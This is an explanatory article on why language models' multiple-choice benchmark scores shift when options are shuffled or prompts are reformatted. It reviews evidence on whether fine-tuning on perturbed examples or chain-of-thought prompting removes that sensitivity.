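# Whether fine-tuning on perturbed examples or chain-of-thought prompting removes benchmark sensitivity in language models

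## What benchmark sensitivity is and how it is measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice exams. Research on this topic most often uses MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects. A model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right, and public leaderboards rank models by such scores.

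Benchmark sensitivity is the change in a model's answers or score when a question is presented differently but keeps its meaning. For example, if an evaluator shuffles the options or changes a punctuation mark in the layout, some of the model's answers change even though the correct answers stay the same, so the score depends on more than the model's knowledge.

Two simple remedies come up regularly: training the model further on varied versions of the same questions, and having it reason in writing before it answers. Researchers disagree about whether either remedy removes the sensitivity or only reduces it. Some think much of the effect comes from how evaluators score the answers. Others expect the sensitivity to last until developers change what they train models to do or the mechanism that relates one part of a text to another.

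### One question in several forms

The table shows an original version of the question "Which metal is liquid at room temperature?" and three perturbations of it, which change how the question is presented but not its correct answer.

| Presentation | Instruction | Options | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Answer the following question. | A. Zinc, B. Mercury, C. Lead, D. Tin | B |
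| Options shuffled | Answer the following question. | A. Lead, B. Tin, C. Zinc, D. Mercury | D |
| Letters replaced by numbers | Answer the following question. | 1. Zinc, 2. Mercury, 3. Lead, 4. Tin | 2 |
| Instruction reworded | Choose the option that best answers the question below. | A. Zinc, B. Mercury, C. Lead, D. Tin | B |

Anyone who knows the answer should get all four right. In real benchmarks, though, some perturbations change slightly more than the order of the options. An option such as "Both A and B" stops making sense once the options move. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) went through three MMLU subjects by hand and rewrote such questions before shuffling the options. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) counted 78 questions with an "all of the above" type of option in a sample of 1,140 from MMLU. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues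 (2024) also report, in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, that more than 95% of MMLU lists its options in a logical order, such as numbers from small to large. Shuffling may therefore remove a small aid to the reader, and a little of the resulting drop in score may not be sensitivity in the strict sense.

Likelihood scoring is one of two ways to find out which option a model has chosen. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the evaluation program compares the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and takes the highest as the model's answer. Suppose the correct answer is B, and the model gives B a probability of 0.36 and A a probability of 0.33. The model is marked correct, and the score does not record how small the margin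 was. A change of layout that shifts a few hundredths from B to A would make the answer wrong.

That version of likelihood scoring, which Alzahrani and colleagues call symbol scoring, is the usual one for MMLU. They also describe hybrid scoring, which shows the model all the options but compares the probabilities of their full texts ("Mercury" against "Zinc"), adjusted for length. A third method, cloze scoring, shows the question with one option at a time, so option order can't affect the score, but models tend to score poorly with it.

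In generation scoring, the model writes its answer as ordinary text, and a program searches the text for the choice. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but the program may mark a correct answer wrong if it looks for a letter and the model writes "It's mercury". A new layout can therefore lower a score by changing how the model phrases its answer, even when its choice stays the same.

### Format sensitivity and position bias

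Research on benchmark sensitivity covers two effects that are easily confused. Format sensitivity is sensitivity to wording, labels, separators and layout. Position bias is a tendency to favour an option because of its position in the list. In the table above, format sensitivity is tested by replacing letters with numbers or rewording the instruction, and position bias is tested by shuffling the options.

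Position bias can be very large. Alzahrani and colleagues moved the correct answer to the same position in every MMLU question and tested 11 models on the result. Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, scored 41.8% on the original test, 66.4% when every correct answer was at A, and 23.4% when every correct answer was at D, because it often picked A. The version that Meta had tuned for conversation tended to pick B instead, and scored 69.4% when every correct answer was there. The direction of the bias therefore varies between models, so an evaluator cannot apply the same correction to all of them.

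The first option in a list is normally labelled A, so a preference for the letter and a preference for the position produce identical results. To separate them, Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order and shuffled these as well. The models still favoured particular symbols, and this preference changed unpredictably from one arrangement to the next. The experiment did not show how much each preference contributes, and most work on option order measures the two together.

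### Spread, flip rate and robust accuracy

Let N be the number of questions and p₁ to pₖ the presentations under which an evaluator asks them. Write a(q, p) = 1 if the model answers question q correctly under presentation p, and 0 if it does not. Write z(q, p) for the option it chooses. Accuracy under one presentation is then

Acc(p) = (1/N) Σ a(q, p), summed over all questions q

and three measures of sensitivity follow from these quantities:

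Accuracy spread = max Acc(p) − min Acc(p), over all presentations p

Flip rate = (1/N) × the number of questions q for which z(q, p) is not the same under every p

Robust accuracy = (1/N) Σ a(q, p₁) · a(q, p₂) · … · a(q, pₖ), summed over all questions q

Spread is the gap between the best and worst scores. Robust accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right every time. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model changes its choice. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) makes explicit that the flip rate compares the content of the options chosen, not their letters. A model that answers B to the metal question both before and after the shuffle has flipped, because its answer changed from mercury to tin.

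A small example shows how far these numbers can come apart. A model answers ten questions under two orders of the options:

| Number of questions | First order | Second order | Does the choice change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | right | right | no |
| 2 | right | wrong | yes |
| 2 | wrong | right | yes |
| 1 | wrong | wrong | no (same wrong option) |

Accuracy is 70% under both orders because gains and losses cancel out, so the spread is zero and the model would look perfectly steady on a leaderboard. But the flip rate is 40%, and robust accuracy is only 50%. If the model had picked two different wrong options for the last question, the flip rate would be 50%.

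Ok and colleagues give the general rule that a model's accuracy under two orders can differ by at most the flip rate. This is because a question on which the choice stays the same is either right under both orders or wrong under both, so it cannot contribute to the difference. A large spread in accuracy therefore proves that many answers changed, but many may also have changed when the spread is small. For this reason, some recent work reports both the flip rate and the spread. *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions about videos, does so over the same ten orders.

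The flip rate has two weaknesses of its own. First, it doesn't measure correctness. A model that always chose the longest option would have a flip rate of zero under any shuffle but a low score. Ok and colleagues therefore split the questions whose answers don't change into stable-correct and stable-wrong. Second, the rate depends on how many presentations the evaluator tries. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), an audit of models that take both text and images, counts a question as flipped if any order changes the answer. With this kind of count, adding orders can never lower the flip rate, and for the same reason it can never raise robust accuracy. A flip rate over two orders is therefore not comparable with one over ten, which may explain many disagreements about how stable a model is.

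Commercial models accessed over the internet can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next, even with the randomness setting at zero. Hanna and Feng caution that some of the flips they recorded may not have been caused by order. A careful evaluator would ask each question twice in identical form and use the rate of disagreement between the two runs as the baseline for measuring sensitivity.

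Hanna and Feng also report a measure of position bias, the recall standard deviation (RStd). It is the standard deviation of four accuracy figures, calculated separately for cases where the correct answer is at A, B, C and D. If each question appears once with its correct answer at each position, differences in difficulty between questions cannot distort the result. RStd detects a preference for a position that holds across the whole test, but it can miss preferences that vary by question. If a model favours A on some questions and D on others, these preferences can offset each other and leave RStd near zero even though a large share of answers change when the options are reordered.

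Gupta and colleagues provide early figures for robust accuracy. They tested ten open models on MMLU in its original order and in two random shuffles. For each shuffle, they counted the questions that a model answered correctly both there and in the original order, then averaged the two results. Llama-3-70B-Instruct went from an ordinary accuracy of 80.3% to 75.3% on this measure, and Gemma-7B-Instruct from 51.7% to 38.0%. No model could have scored higher on this measure, because a question counts only if the model also answers it correctly in the original order. The fact that all ten scored lower is therefore less informative than the difference in their losses, with Gemma losing more than a quarter of its score and Llama about a sixteenth.

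### How researchers established the problem

People who worked with language models already knew by 2023 that small changes to a prompt could change a model's answer. That year, researchers began to measure this effect systematically, keeping the meaning of the question fixed.

Researchers tested option order first. In August, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT, both from OpenAI, on five sets of questions in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*. In one example, GPT-4 correctly answered "hen house", then switched to "outside of bedroom window" when three of the five options traded places. For each set, they calculated the highest and lowest accuracy that someone who knew the answers could produce by choosing the option order for each question. The lowest figure is the same as robust accuracy, because under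 the least favourable order a model keeps only the questions it gets right in every order. Even GPT-4's accuracy on single MMLU subjects moved by up to 30 points.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also conjectured that a model's answer flips when the model is unsure between its top two or three options, and that the options' positions then decide which one it picks. Their evidence was indirect because they could not see either model's probabilities. Later work by Ok and colleagues on open models fits the uncertainty part of this conjecture well. They compared the gap in probability between the model's two leading options on questions where the answer flipped and questions where it did not. In a randomly drawn pair with one question of each kind, the question whose answer flipped has the narrower gap about 85% of the time. This is a correlation, and Ok and colleagues leave open whether the model's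 uncertainty causes the flips.

Two months later, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) published *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, the paper people cite most for format sensitivity. They wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent layouts for a task. It varies the capitalisation of words like "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation after them, the spacing between fields and the style of numbering, but not the words themselves. They then drew ten layouts at random for each of 53 classification tasks. With LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy varied by up to 76 points across layouts. On one task, adding a space after each double colon raised accuracy from 7.6% to 63.8%.

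The 76-point spread was the extreme, and the median was 7.5 points. That is still more than the margin by which many new models beat old ones, and it is a low estimate because testing more layouts can only widen the gap between the best and the worst. The effect persisted in larger models and with more worked examples in the prompt. It also depended on the scoring method. When Sclar and colleagues changed a single element of a layout, accuracy moved by at least 5 points in 11% of cases under likelihood scoring, and in 24% of cases when they required the model's written output to begin with the exact answer.

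A layout's effect on one model's score correlated only weakly with its effect on another's, so changing the layout can change how models rank. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points under one layout, it trailed by at least 2 points under another about 14% of the time.

Alzahrani and colleagues reported in February 2024 that small changes to MMLU moved some of their 11 models by as many as eight places in the rankings. Yi-6B, a small Chinese model, ranked third under the standard set-up but fell to seventh or eighth when they replaced the answer letters with rare symbols or used cloze scoring. Rank changes exaggerate differences when models' scores are close, and Yi-6B and the much larger Llama-2-70B-chat began a hundredth of a point apart. Dropping the subject name from the instruction, or ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", barely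 changed the order of the models. A model that is stable under a reworded instruction may therefore still be sensitive to shuffled answer choices.

Newer models are still sensitive to small formatting changes. Evaluators often put a few solved questions before the real one to show the model what is wanted, usually separated by line breaks. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 separators and changed nothing else. Accuracy on MMLU varied by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. They could put any of these models in first place by choosing the separator. The effect depended heavily on the test. Qwen's scores varied by at most 2 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

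The largest spread Su and colleagues found was 45.6 points, for GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. It scored 33.0% with a question mark as the separator and 78.6% with an at sign. Its average over all 30 separators was 69.3%, so the spread mostly reflects very low scores with one or a few of them. OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities, so Su and colleagues had to use generation scoring for this model alone. The standard program for extracting answers did not read GPT-4o's output correctly, and they had to write another. It is hard to tell how much of the drop came from the model and how much from the extraction.

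Better models have since replaced all of these, but the effect persists in open models. In October 2026, Ok and colleagues reported results for 41 of them, with up to 72 billion parameters. On questions with at least three options, accuracy varied by an average of 16.7 points depending on which letter held the correct answer.

### The proposed remedies and what it would take to remove the effect

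Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. For each example, training slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the desired answer more probable. Fine-tuning on perturbed examples uses several presentations of the same question, each paired with the correct answer. Across the four rows of the table above, for example, the correct responses to the same question include B, D and 2. For a model trained on all four rows, letter and position no longer predict the correct answer, because only its content, mercury, stays the same.

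Chain-of-thought prompting changes the prompt without changing the model. The prompt asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, for instance that zinc, lead and tin all melt far above room temperature. This is meant to let the model settle on a metal before it names a letter, so that it then only has to find the letter listed with mercury. Reasoning models, which developers train to produce long reasoning of this sort, do this without being asked. The benefit is harder to measure because the evaluator usually has to switch from likelihood scoring to generation scoring once a model writes out its reasoning, so the prompting and the scoring method change at the same time.

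A more sceptical view of both remedies starts from the causal attention used in most language models. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on information from other tokens while it processes one token. When attention is causal, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In the original version of the example, the model processes "Zinc" without access to the other three metals and "Tin" with access to all three. Shuffling the options changes which of the others the model can draw on when it processes each one. If this asymmetry is the root cause of benchmark sensitivity, training and prompting might compensate for it without removing it.

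A remedy can shrink the spread on one test and leave most of the sensitivity in place, so it is worth defining removal in advance. The effect must disappear on individual questions as well as on average, because the spread can be zero even when the flip rate is 40%. The flip rate must therefore be no higher than the disagreement between two identical runs.

The sensitivity must also disappear under presentations that the model did not see in training. A model trained on shuffled letters may have learned to handle only shuffled letters, which an evaluator could check by switching to numbers or rewording the instruction. For a remedy that involves no training, such as chain-of-thought prompting, the equivalent check is to test it on more kinds of perturbation than the one that prompted its use.

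Finally, accuracy must not fall. In the example with ten questions, the model changes its answer to four when the order changes. Suppose a remedy makes it give the same answer to each of those four under both orders and changes nothing else. The flip rate drops to zero, but the model could now get anywhere from five to nine questions right. It originally got seven right under either order, so it must now answer at least two of those four correctly to maintain its accuracy.

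## The case for fine-tuning on perturbed examples

Training makes a model rely on whatever helps it predict the correct responses. If B is correct more often than the other letters, the model can learn to favor B. If every question comes with the same instruction, the model can tie its answers to that instruction. Fine-tuning on perturbed examples varies the presentation so that these cues no longer help predict the answer, and the model should learn to ignore letters, positions and wording.

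### What the loss rewards

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's predictions are from the correct responses, and training adjusts the model to lower it. Let x(q, t, o) be the prompt that puts question q into template t (a fixed wording and layout) with the options in order o. Let y(q, t, o) be the correct response to that prompt, such as "B", and let P(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to it. Ordinary fine-tuning uses one template t₀ and one order o₀ for each question:

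Single loss = −(1/N) Σ log P( y(q, t₀, o₀) | x(q, t₀, o₀) ), summed over all N questions q

Fine-tuning on perturbed examples replaces this with an average over a set of templates T and a set of orders O:

Augmented loss = −(1/N) Σ (1 / (|T| × |O|)) Σ Σ log P( y(q, t, o) | x(q, t, o) ), summed over all questions q, templates t and orders o

Here |T| and |O| are the numbers of templates and orders. Four options have 24 orders, so with ten templates each question has 240 presentations. Training on all of them would be slow, so developers usually draw a template or an order at random each time a question comes up, which approximates the same average over a long run.

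The table applies two rules to the question "Which metal is liquid at room temperature?" in four of its 24 orders.

| Options A, B, C, D | Correct response | Rule "answer B" | Rule "answer with mercury's letter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zinc, Mercury, Lead, Tin | B | right | right |
| Mercury, Lead, Tin, Zinc | A | wrong | right |
| Lead, Tin, Zinc, Mercury | D | wrong | right |
| Tin, Zinc, Mercury, Lead | C | wrong | right |

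A model trained only on the first row can reach zero loss with either rule, so the loss doesn't favour the second. Across all 24 orders of the options, mercury appears under each letter six times. A model that uses only the letter can then do no better than assign each letter a probability of 0.25.

A milder preference for a position also raises the loss. Suppose a model gives mercury a weight of 3 and each of the other three metals a weight of 1, then divides by the total to get probabilities. Mercury gets 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If the model then doubles the weight of whichever option comes first, mercury's probability rises to 0.67 in the quarter of orders where it comes first but falls to 0.43 in the rest, and the average loss rises to 0.74. Any other bonus tied only to position would also raise the loss, because the average counts all positions equally and a fall in probability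 increases the loss more than an equal rise reduces it.

This is a strong argument, but it concerns the lowest point of the loss on the training questions, and training may stop short of that point. A model that ignores position on those questions may still rely on it when unsure of the answer to a new one. The loss is also computed separately for each presentation of a question, so giving the same wrong answer to two presentations does not lower it. Some later methods add a consistency loss for this reason.

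### From instruction tuning to PAFT

The idea has roots in instruction tuning, in which developers fine-tune a model on many tasks written as instructions. In 2021, Google's FLAN and the BigScience collaboration's T0 both used several templates for each dataset. The main aim was to get models to handle tasks they had not been trained on, but the variety also made relying on one wording less useful during training.

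Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea directly to format sensitivity in *PAFT*, short for prompt-agnostic fine-tuning. In their opening example, changing one word in a prompt raises a model's accuracy from 66.9% to 86.3%. They had ten language models write alternative prompts for each task, half with human-written examples to follow and half without. They kept 400 prompts for training and 50 others for testing. PAFT picks a training prompt at random, uses it for a few steps, then picks another, so the model is trained on many wordings in a single pass through the data.

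Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B in this way on tests of common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies of the model on one prompt each. The table gives the average and standard deviation of accuracy across the 50 unseen prompts.

| Training | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 61.2% | 8.4 points |
| One prompt written by people | 81.9% | 4.8 points |
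| One prompt chosen by an automatic search (the best single-prompt result) | 83.3% | 3.6 points |
| PAFT | 87.6% | 1.6 points |

PAFT more than halved the variation and raised accuracy. The PAFT row uses the best number of steps per prompt for each test, but that choice barely affects the result. With four steps per prompt throughout, average accuracy is 87.5%. The method also does not need hundreds of prompts, since about ten good ones gave most of the benefit.

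Some of the spread remained, mainly on RACE, a set of reading questions from school exams. On its middle-school part, the standard deviation was still 2.2 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 50 prompts would be about ten points apart. The same ten models generated the training and test prompts, so the test prompts were new wordings of a familiar kind. PAFT varies the prompt but leaves the options in their usual order, so its success provides little evidence about position bias.

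### Labelling columns with several templates

Data analysts often need to work out what a column in a table contains. For example, a column with the entries London, Boston and Seattle should get the label "Location". A language model can do this as a multiple-choice task. *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (Meng, Cao and Pottinger, 2025) uses two datasets for this task, one with 78 possible labels and the other with 91. In the paper's example, an existing system labelled the entry "on-schedule" as "Status Type" under one instruction and "Date" under another.

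Meng and colleagues fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that takes little compute and that PAFT also uses. A model stores much of what it has learned in large grids of numbers. LoRA leaves a d × d grid W unchanged and learns two thin grids, A (d × r) and B (r × d), whose product it adds to W. It therefore trains 2dr numbers, while full fine-tuning would train d². With d = 4,096 and r = 16, the value they chose for r, that is about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

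Meng and colleagues trained some models on one template and others on three, then tested both groups on one of the training templates and two new ones. One new template was deliberately chatty, with remarks such as "It would be cool, I think." Scores are F1 out of 100, which balances missed labels against wrong ones. With a small amount of training data, the smallest model scored 47.0 on its single training template and 20.0 on the chatty one. When trained on three templates instead, it scored 51.9 and 51.2. No model trained on three templates with this little data varied by more than 3.3 points across the test templates.

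These models belong to the FLAN family and had already trained on many templates for other tasks, but their scores on this task still depended on the template. Before any further training, an 11-billion-parameter version scored 38.1 on one template and 19.9 on the chatty one. Training on varied templates for the task itself seems to matter more than training on varied templates in general.

Two features of the design favour the method. The three versions of each column differed in their entries as well as their wording, and in the small-data comparison they gave the model three times as many training examples. Meng and colleagues controlled for the number of examples in a second comparison, in which one group was trained on every column in one template and the other on a third of the columns in three templates. The advantage was much smaller there, but for the largest FLAN model the variation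 still fell from nearly 4 points to 2.3, even with far fewer labelled columns.

### A small fall after shuffling

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, report a result that seems to support fine-tuning as a way to reduce sensitivity to option order. They used a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as which drug treats which disease, to generate 24,660 medical questions with worked reasoning. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on these questions. On 3,675 separate test questions, its accuracy fell from 75.95% to 74.91% when they shuffled the options. A second version was trained on part of the data with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts at an answer. Shuffling reduced its accuracy from 83.62% to 82.45%.

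This evidence is weaker than it looks because Kansal and Jha shuffled only the wrong options and kept the correct one in place, so their test could not detect a preference for the position of the correct answer. The training they describe also does not use shuffled copies of the questions. They credit the stability to the quality of the reasoning in the training data. That may be right, but improving the reasoning is a different remedy from fine-tuning on perturbed examples.

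There is also no shuffled score for Qwen3-14B before the medical training. Li, Li and colleagues (2026, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*) tested Qwen3 models without further fine-tuning, moving the correct answers in MMLU from one position to another. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, accuracy varied by 5.0 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2.9 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. Moving the correct answer is a harsher test, but given variation of this size, a one-point fall on the milder test might well have occurred without the medical training.

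Even a perfect test of this kind would leave the flip rate unknown, because gains and losses can cancel out, as in the earlier example with ten questions. A fall of 1.04 points on 3,675 questions is a net loss of 38 correct answers. If the first model lost 38 and gained none, its flip rate would be about 1%. If instead all 884 questions it had answered wrongly before the shuffle became right and 922 correct answers became wrong, the two scores would be the same but the flip rate would be 49%. The true rate is probably near the lower end for a model this accurate, but one cannot establish that from the two scores.

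Like RStd, statistics on how often a model picks each letter can hide flips. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) explains that when every option appears equally often in every position, the spread in these rates equals the flip rate multiplied by the skew towards particular letters among the questions that flip. If 30% of answers flip and the skew is 5 points, the overall spread is 1.5 points.

### Experiments that separate shuffling from extra training

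Direct measurements of how often models change their answers give fine-tuning more modest support. Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, studied Laya, a small decision model that scores each option and writes no text. They asked it 951 questions in several orders. The original model changed its answer on 25.8% of them. After fine-tuning on 2,818 examples with shuffled options, that rate fell to 7.2%.

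Khan and L also trained on the same examples without shuffling, and the flip rate fell to 11.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning the task, and shuffling accounted for only 4.2 points. Average accuracy was almost identical in the two fine-tuned versions, at 86.6% without shuffling and 86.3% with it, so the difference in flip rates could not be seen from accuracy alone. The 4.2 points are also uncertain, because when Khan and L repeated the training from different random starting points, flip rates ranged from 7.2% to 9.6% with shuffling and from 8.6% to 13.8% without.

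In a further test, the models chose among 12 options with identical descriptions, so only position and an arbitrary name could guide the choice. The original Laya gave the most likely position 4.9 times the probability of the least likely one. The ratio was 2.2 after shuffled training and 1.4 after training without shuffling. Shuffled training therefore left a stronger position preference on identical options, even though it led to fewer flips on real questions. A language model wrote the questions and answers for both training and testing, so the fine-tuned versions may have performed better than they would on questions written by people.

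Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, ran a much larger comparison. They fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on 891,107 examples, after balancing them so that the correct option appeared equally often at every position. Some copies of the model were trained on the data again with each question's options randomly reshuffled on every pass, while a control repeated the same orders. The table gives averages over seven test sets and shows how far robust accuracy falls below average accuracy.

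| Training | Average accuracy | Fall to robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.9% | 10.4 points |
| Two passes, new orders | 68.6% | 9.8 points |
| Four passes, new orders | 67.7% | 9.5 points |
| Four passes, same orders | 67.1% | 14.2 points |

New orders helped a good deal compared with the control, but removed less than a tenth of the gap compared with the baseline. This is probably because repeated training on the same questions makes a model overfit, meaning that it learns details of the training set that do not hold elsewhere. Reordering then has to undo this harm before it can bring any benefit. Average accuracy on the three test sets least like the training data also fell, from 59.5% to 57.1% after four passes with new orders and to 56.9% with the same orders, so repetition is a more likely cause than shuffling.

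The baseline model remained sensitive to order even though its training data was balanced, with each position correct equally often. Liu and colleagues subtracted the model's general preference for each position from its predictions, but the gap did not shrink. They conclude that the effect of order mostly varies by question. The argument from the loss can apply to such effects on the training questions, because the model sees several orders of each, but it gives no guarantee for new questions.

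### How fine-tuning can leave or add bias

Fine-tuning can also teach the habits that shuffling is meant to remove. In the earlier example, doubling the weight of the first option raised the loss from 0.69 to 0.74 because mercury came first in only a quarter of the orders. If the correct option came first in half of the training examples, the same doubling would lower the average loss to 0.63, and training would push the model towards it. The extra weight could then determine the model's answer to questions where it was unsure.

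*Investigating Fine-Tuning of Language Models for Multiple-Choice Questions*, an MIT thesis (Wang, 2024), examines which properties of the training data matter for this kind of bias. Models did best when the training data matched the test data in qualities and distribution. Larger and better balanced training sets also raised accuracy. This fits the idea that models absorb the patterns in their training sets, helpful or not, but higher accuracy does not by itself show that a bias is gone.

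Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Exploiting Primacy Effect To Improve Large Language Models*, compared four open models before and after their developers' instruction tuning. The task was to match a customer's message, such as "I need a new PIN", to one label from a list of 54 to 150. They moved the correct label through every position in the list and report that the tuned versions favoured early labels more strongly than the untuned ones. They suspect the models learned this preference from human habits in the tuning data, but did not test that explanation.

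Their accuracy figures for the 150-label test are more mixed than this conclusion suggests. Putting the correct label first raised the accuracy of the tuned Llama-3-8B by 26 points and that of the original by 16. For Mistral-7B, the gains were 29 points for the tuned version and 36 for the original. The tuned Llama-3-8B was also more accurate than the original at every position, so a model can have a stronger bias and still perform better.

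Raimondi and Gabbrielli's result counts against the assumption that any fine-tuning will reduce position bias, but it is not direct evidence against training on shuffled copies of questions, because they studied general instruction tuning. Khan and L found that ordinary fine-tuning on the task cut flips by more than half, so the effect appears to depend on the data and the task. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, also found that a preference for particular options persists through fine-tuning, so they changed the loss.

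Format sensitivity most clearly shows the danger of training on a single presentation. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on one column-labelling template, and its F1 score fell by an average of 58 points on two new templates. Training on three templates brought the score on the plainly worded new template back to about the level of the training template. It raised the score on the chatty new template by 33 points, which did not close the gap.

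### Stable answers from memory

A fine-tuned model may also keep its answers steady because it has memorized them. In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) removed the questions from six benchmarks and gave 17 open models only the options. Qwen2-72B chose the correct option on 48.8% of MMLU items, almost twice the rate of random guessing. They call this "answer bias", which is distinct from a preference for certain option positions. Shuffling the options hardly affected it. On ARC-Challenge, average accuracy without the questions went from 38.4% to 38.2%.

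To find the cause, Cao and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B on test questions from 15 subjects of CMMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark, and left out 15 other subjects. When the model saw only the answer options, its accuracy rose from 33.3% to 62.9% in the trained subjects, but only from 32.0% to 34.4% in the others. If the model had learned a general trick for spotting correct options, both groups should have improved by similar amounts, so the difference suggests that it memorized particular sets of options.

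This is a problem for anyone who fine-tunes on perturbed copies of a benchmark's own questions and then tests on that benchmark. A model that sees the metal question in all 24 orders cannot succeed by memorising "B", but it can memorise that mercury is the answer when the other options are zinc, lead and tin. That is enough to bring the augmented loss on this question to zero. The model would score well, with a flip rate of zero and perfect robust accuracy, even if it had learned nothing about melting points.

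An evaluator can catch this by keeping the same four metals and asking which one manufacturers use to galvanise steel. The answer is zinc, but a model that had only memorised the set of options would still choose mercury. A stability gain on the training questions could come entirely from memory, so a broader safeguard is to test on questions that were not used for fine-tuning, as the PAFT, column-labelling and medical experiments did.

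## The case for reasoning before answering, and the evidence against it

Chain-of-thought prompting does not change the model's weights, so it cannot make answers more consistent by making the model memorise a test. The case for it is that the model writes its reasoning after the whole prompt, and each token it writes can draw on everything before it.

### A way around causal attention

When a model answers the metal question directly, it has to finish comparing the options in the single step that produces the letter. Under causal attention, what it stored for "Zinc" can't reflect a comparison with mercury, which comes later in the list. If the model first writes that zinc melts at about 420 °C and mercury at about −39 °C, it does so after reading all four options, and the step that produces the letter can then use a finished comparison.

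A reading test makes the difficulty plainer, because the prompt also contains a passage, and the passage may come last. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, set out the problem formally. Let C be the passage (the context), Q the question and O the options. Let hₜ be the hidden state at token t, meaning the list of numbers in which the model stores what it has computed there. Causal attention implies

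hₜ = f(x₁, …, xₜ)

where x₁ to xₜ are the tokens up to and including t, and f is the model's computation. If the prompt runs question, options, passage, the hidden states for the options are

h_O = f(Q, O)

and come out the same whatever passage follows. If the passage comes first, they are

h_O = f(C, Q, O)

and can record how well each option fits the passage.

When the passage comes last, the model can still use both the passage and the options in its final step, so it has lost no information. But it must match them in that single step, using option states that it formed without the passage. Ok and Lee accept that a good enough model could do this, so the formula alone does not show that accuracy must fall. Written reasoning should help a model that cannot, because each reasoning token depends on Q, O, C and all the reasoning before it, which gives the model many more steps to compare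 the options with the passage.

### Moving the passage

Ok and Lee tested 21 open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of four-option reading questions: the middle-school and high-school parts of RACE, science questions from SciQ, and logic problems from LogiQA. Under likelihood scoring, average accuracy was 69.26% with the passage first and 54.54% with the passage last, a gap of 14.72 points.

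Models may be less accurate when the passage comes last because they are less familiar with that order, as training data may contain more prompts with the passage first. Instruction data especially favours passage-first prompts, so if this were the cause, instruction-tuned models should show a larger gap. Ok and Lee compared nine models with their tuned versions and found almost the same gap (14.7 points before tuning, 14.1 after). Showing the models five solved examples with the passage last raised accuracy in that order by only 3.1 points.

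Another possible explanation, that the models forget the options because a long passage separates them from the answer, seems unlikely. When Ok and Lee asked the models to repeat the options word for word, the models succeeded 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% with it first.

The evidence for one-way processing comes partly from models built differently. Flan-T5, which processes the prompt with attention in both directions, had a gap of 2.3 points. Ok and Lee also point to BERT and two related models, whose gap was close to zero, but these scored only 20% to 24%, no better than guessing, so changing the order could hardly lower their scores. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model, is a fairer comparison. It lets tokens within a block draw on each other in both directions, and it scored 77.6% with the passage first and 78.0% with it last. FalconMamba, which has no attention mechanism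 but processes text strictly from left to right, fell from 72.2% to 54.0%. The direction of processing therefore seems to matter more than attention itself.

Ok and Lee also copied option states from a run with the passage first into a run with the passage last. This raised average accuracy by 6.0 points, although six of the 21 models got worse. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points. When they instead put the passage first and stopped the options from drawing on it, accuracy fell to 42.5%, well below the 54.5% that the models reached with the passage last. Several Qwen models dropped to the level of guessing, so this intervention probably damaged more than the pathway it was meant to block.

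The formal argument also doesn't explain why the gap depends on which option is correct. When the passage comes last, the representations of options A and D both lack information about it, yet the gap was 22.4 points when the correct answer was A and 9.9 points when it was D. Ok and Lee attribute this difference to D's being nearer to the passage. If they are right, distance matters as well as the direction of processing.

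### Half the gap, or most of it

Ok and Lee tested written reasoning by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompts. They ran the same test on Google's commercial model Gemini 3 Flash, with its built-in reasoning switched off.

| Models and prompt | Passage first | Passage last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 open models, direct answer | 69.3% | 54.5% | 14.72 points |
| 21 open models, chain-of-thought | 58.1% | 50.6% | 7.47 points |
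| Gemini 3 Flash, direct answer | 87.4% | 75.5% | 11.84 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash, chain-of-thought | 92.9% | 90.9% | 1.97 points |

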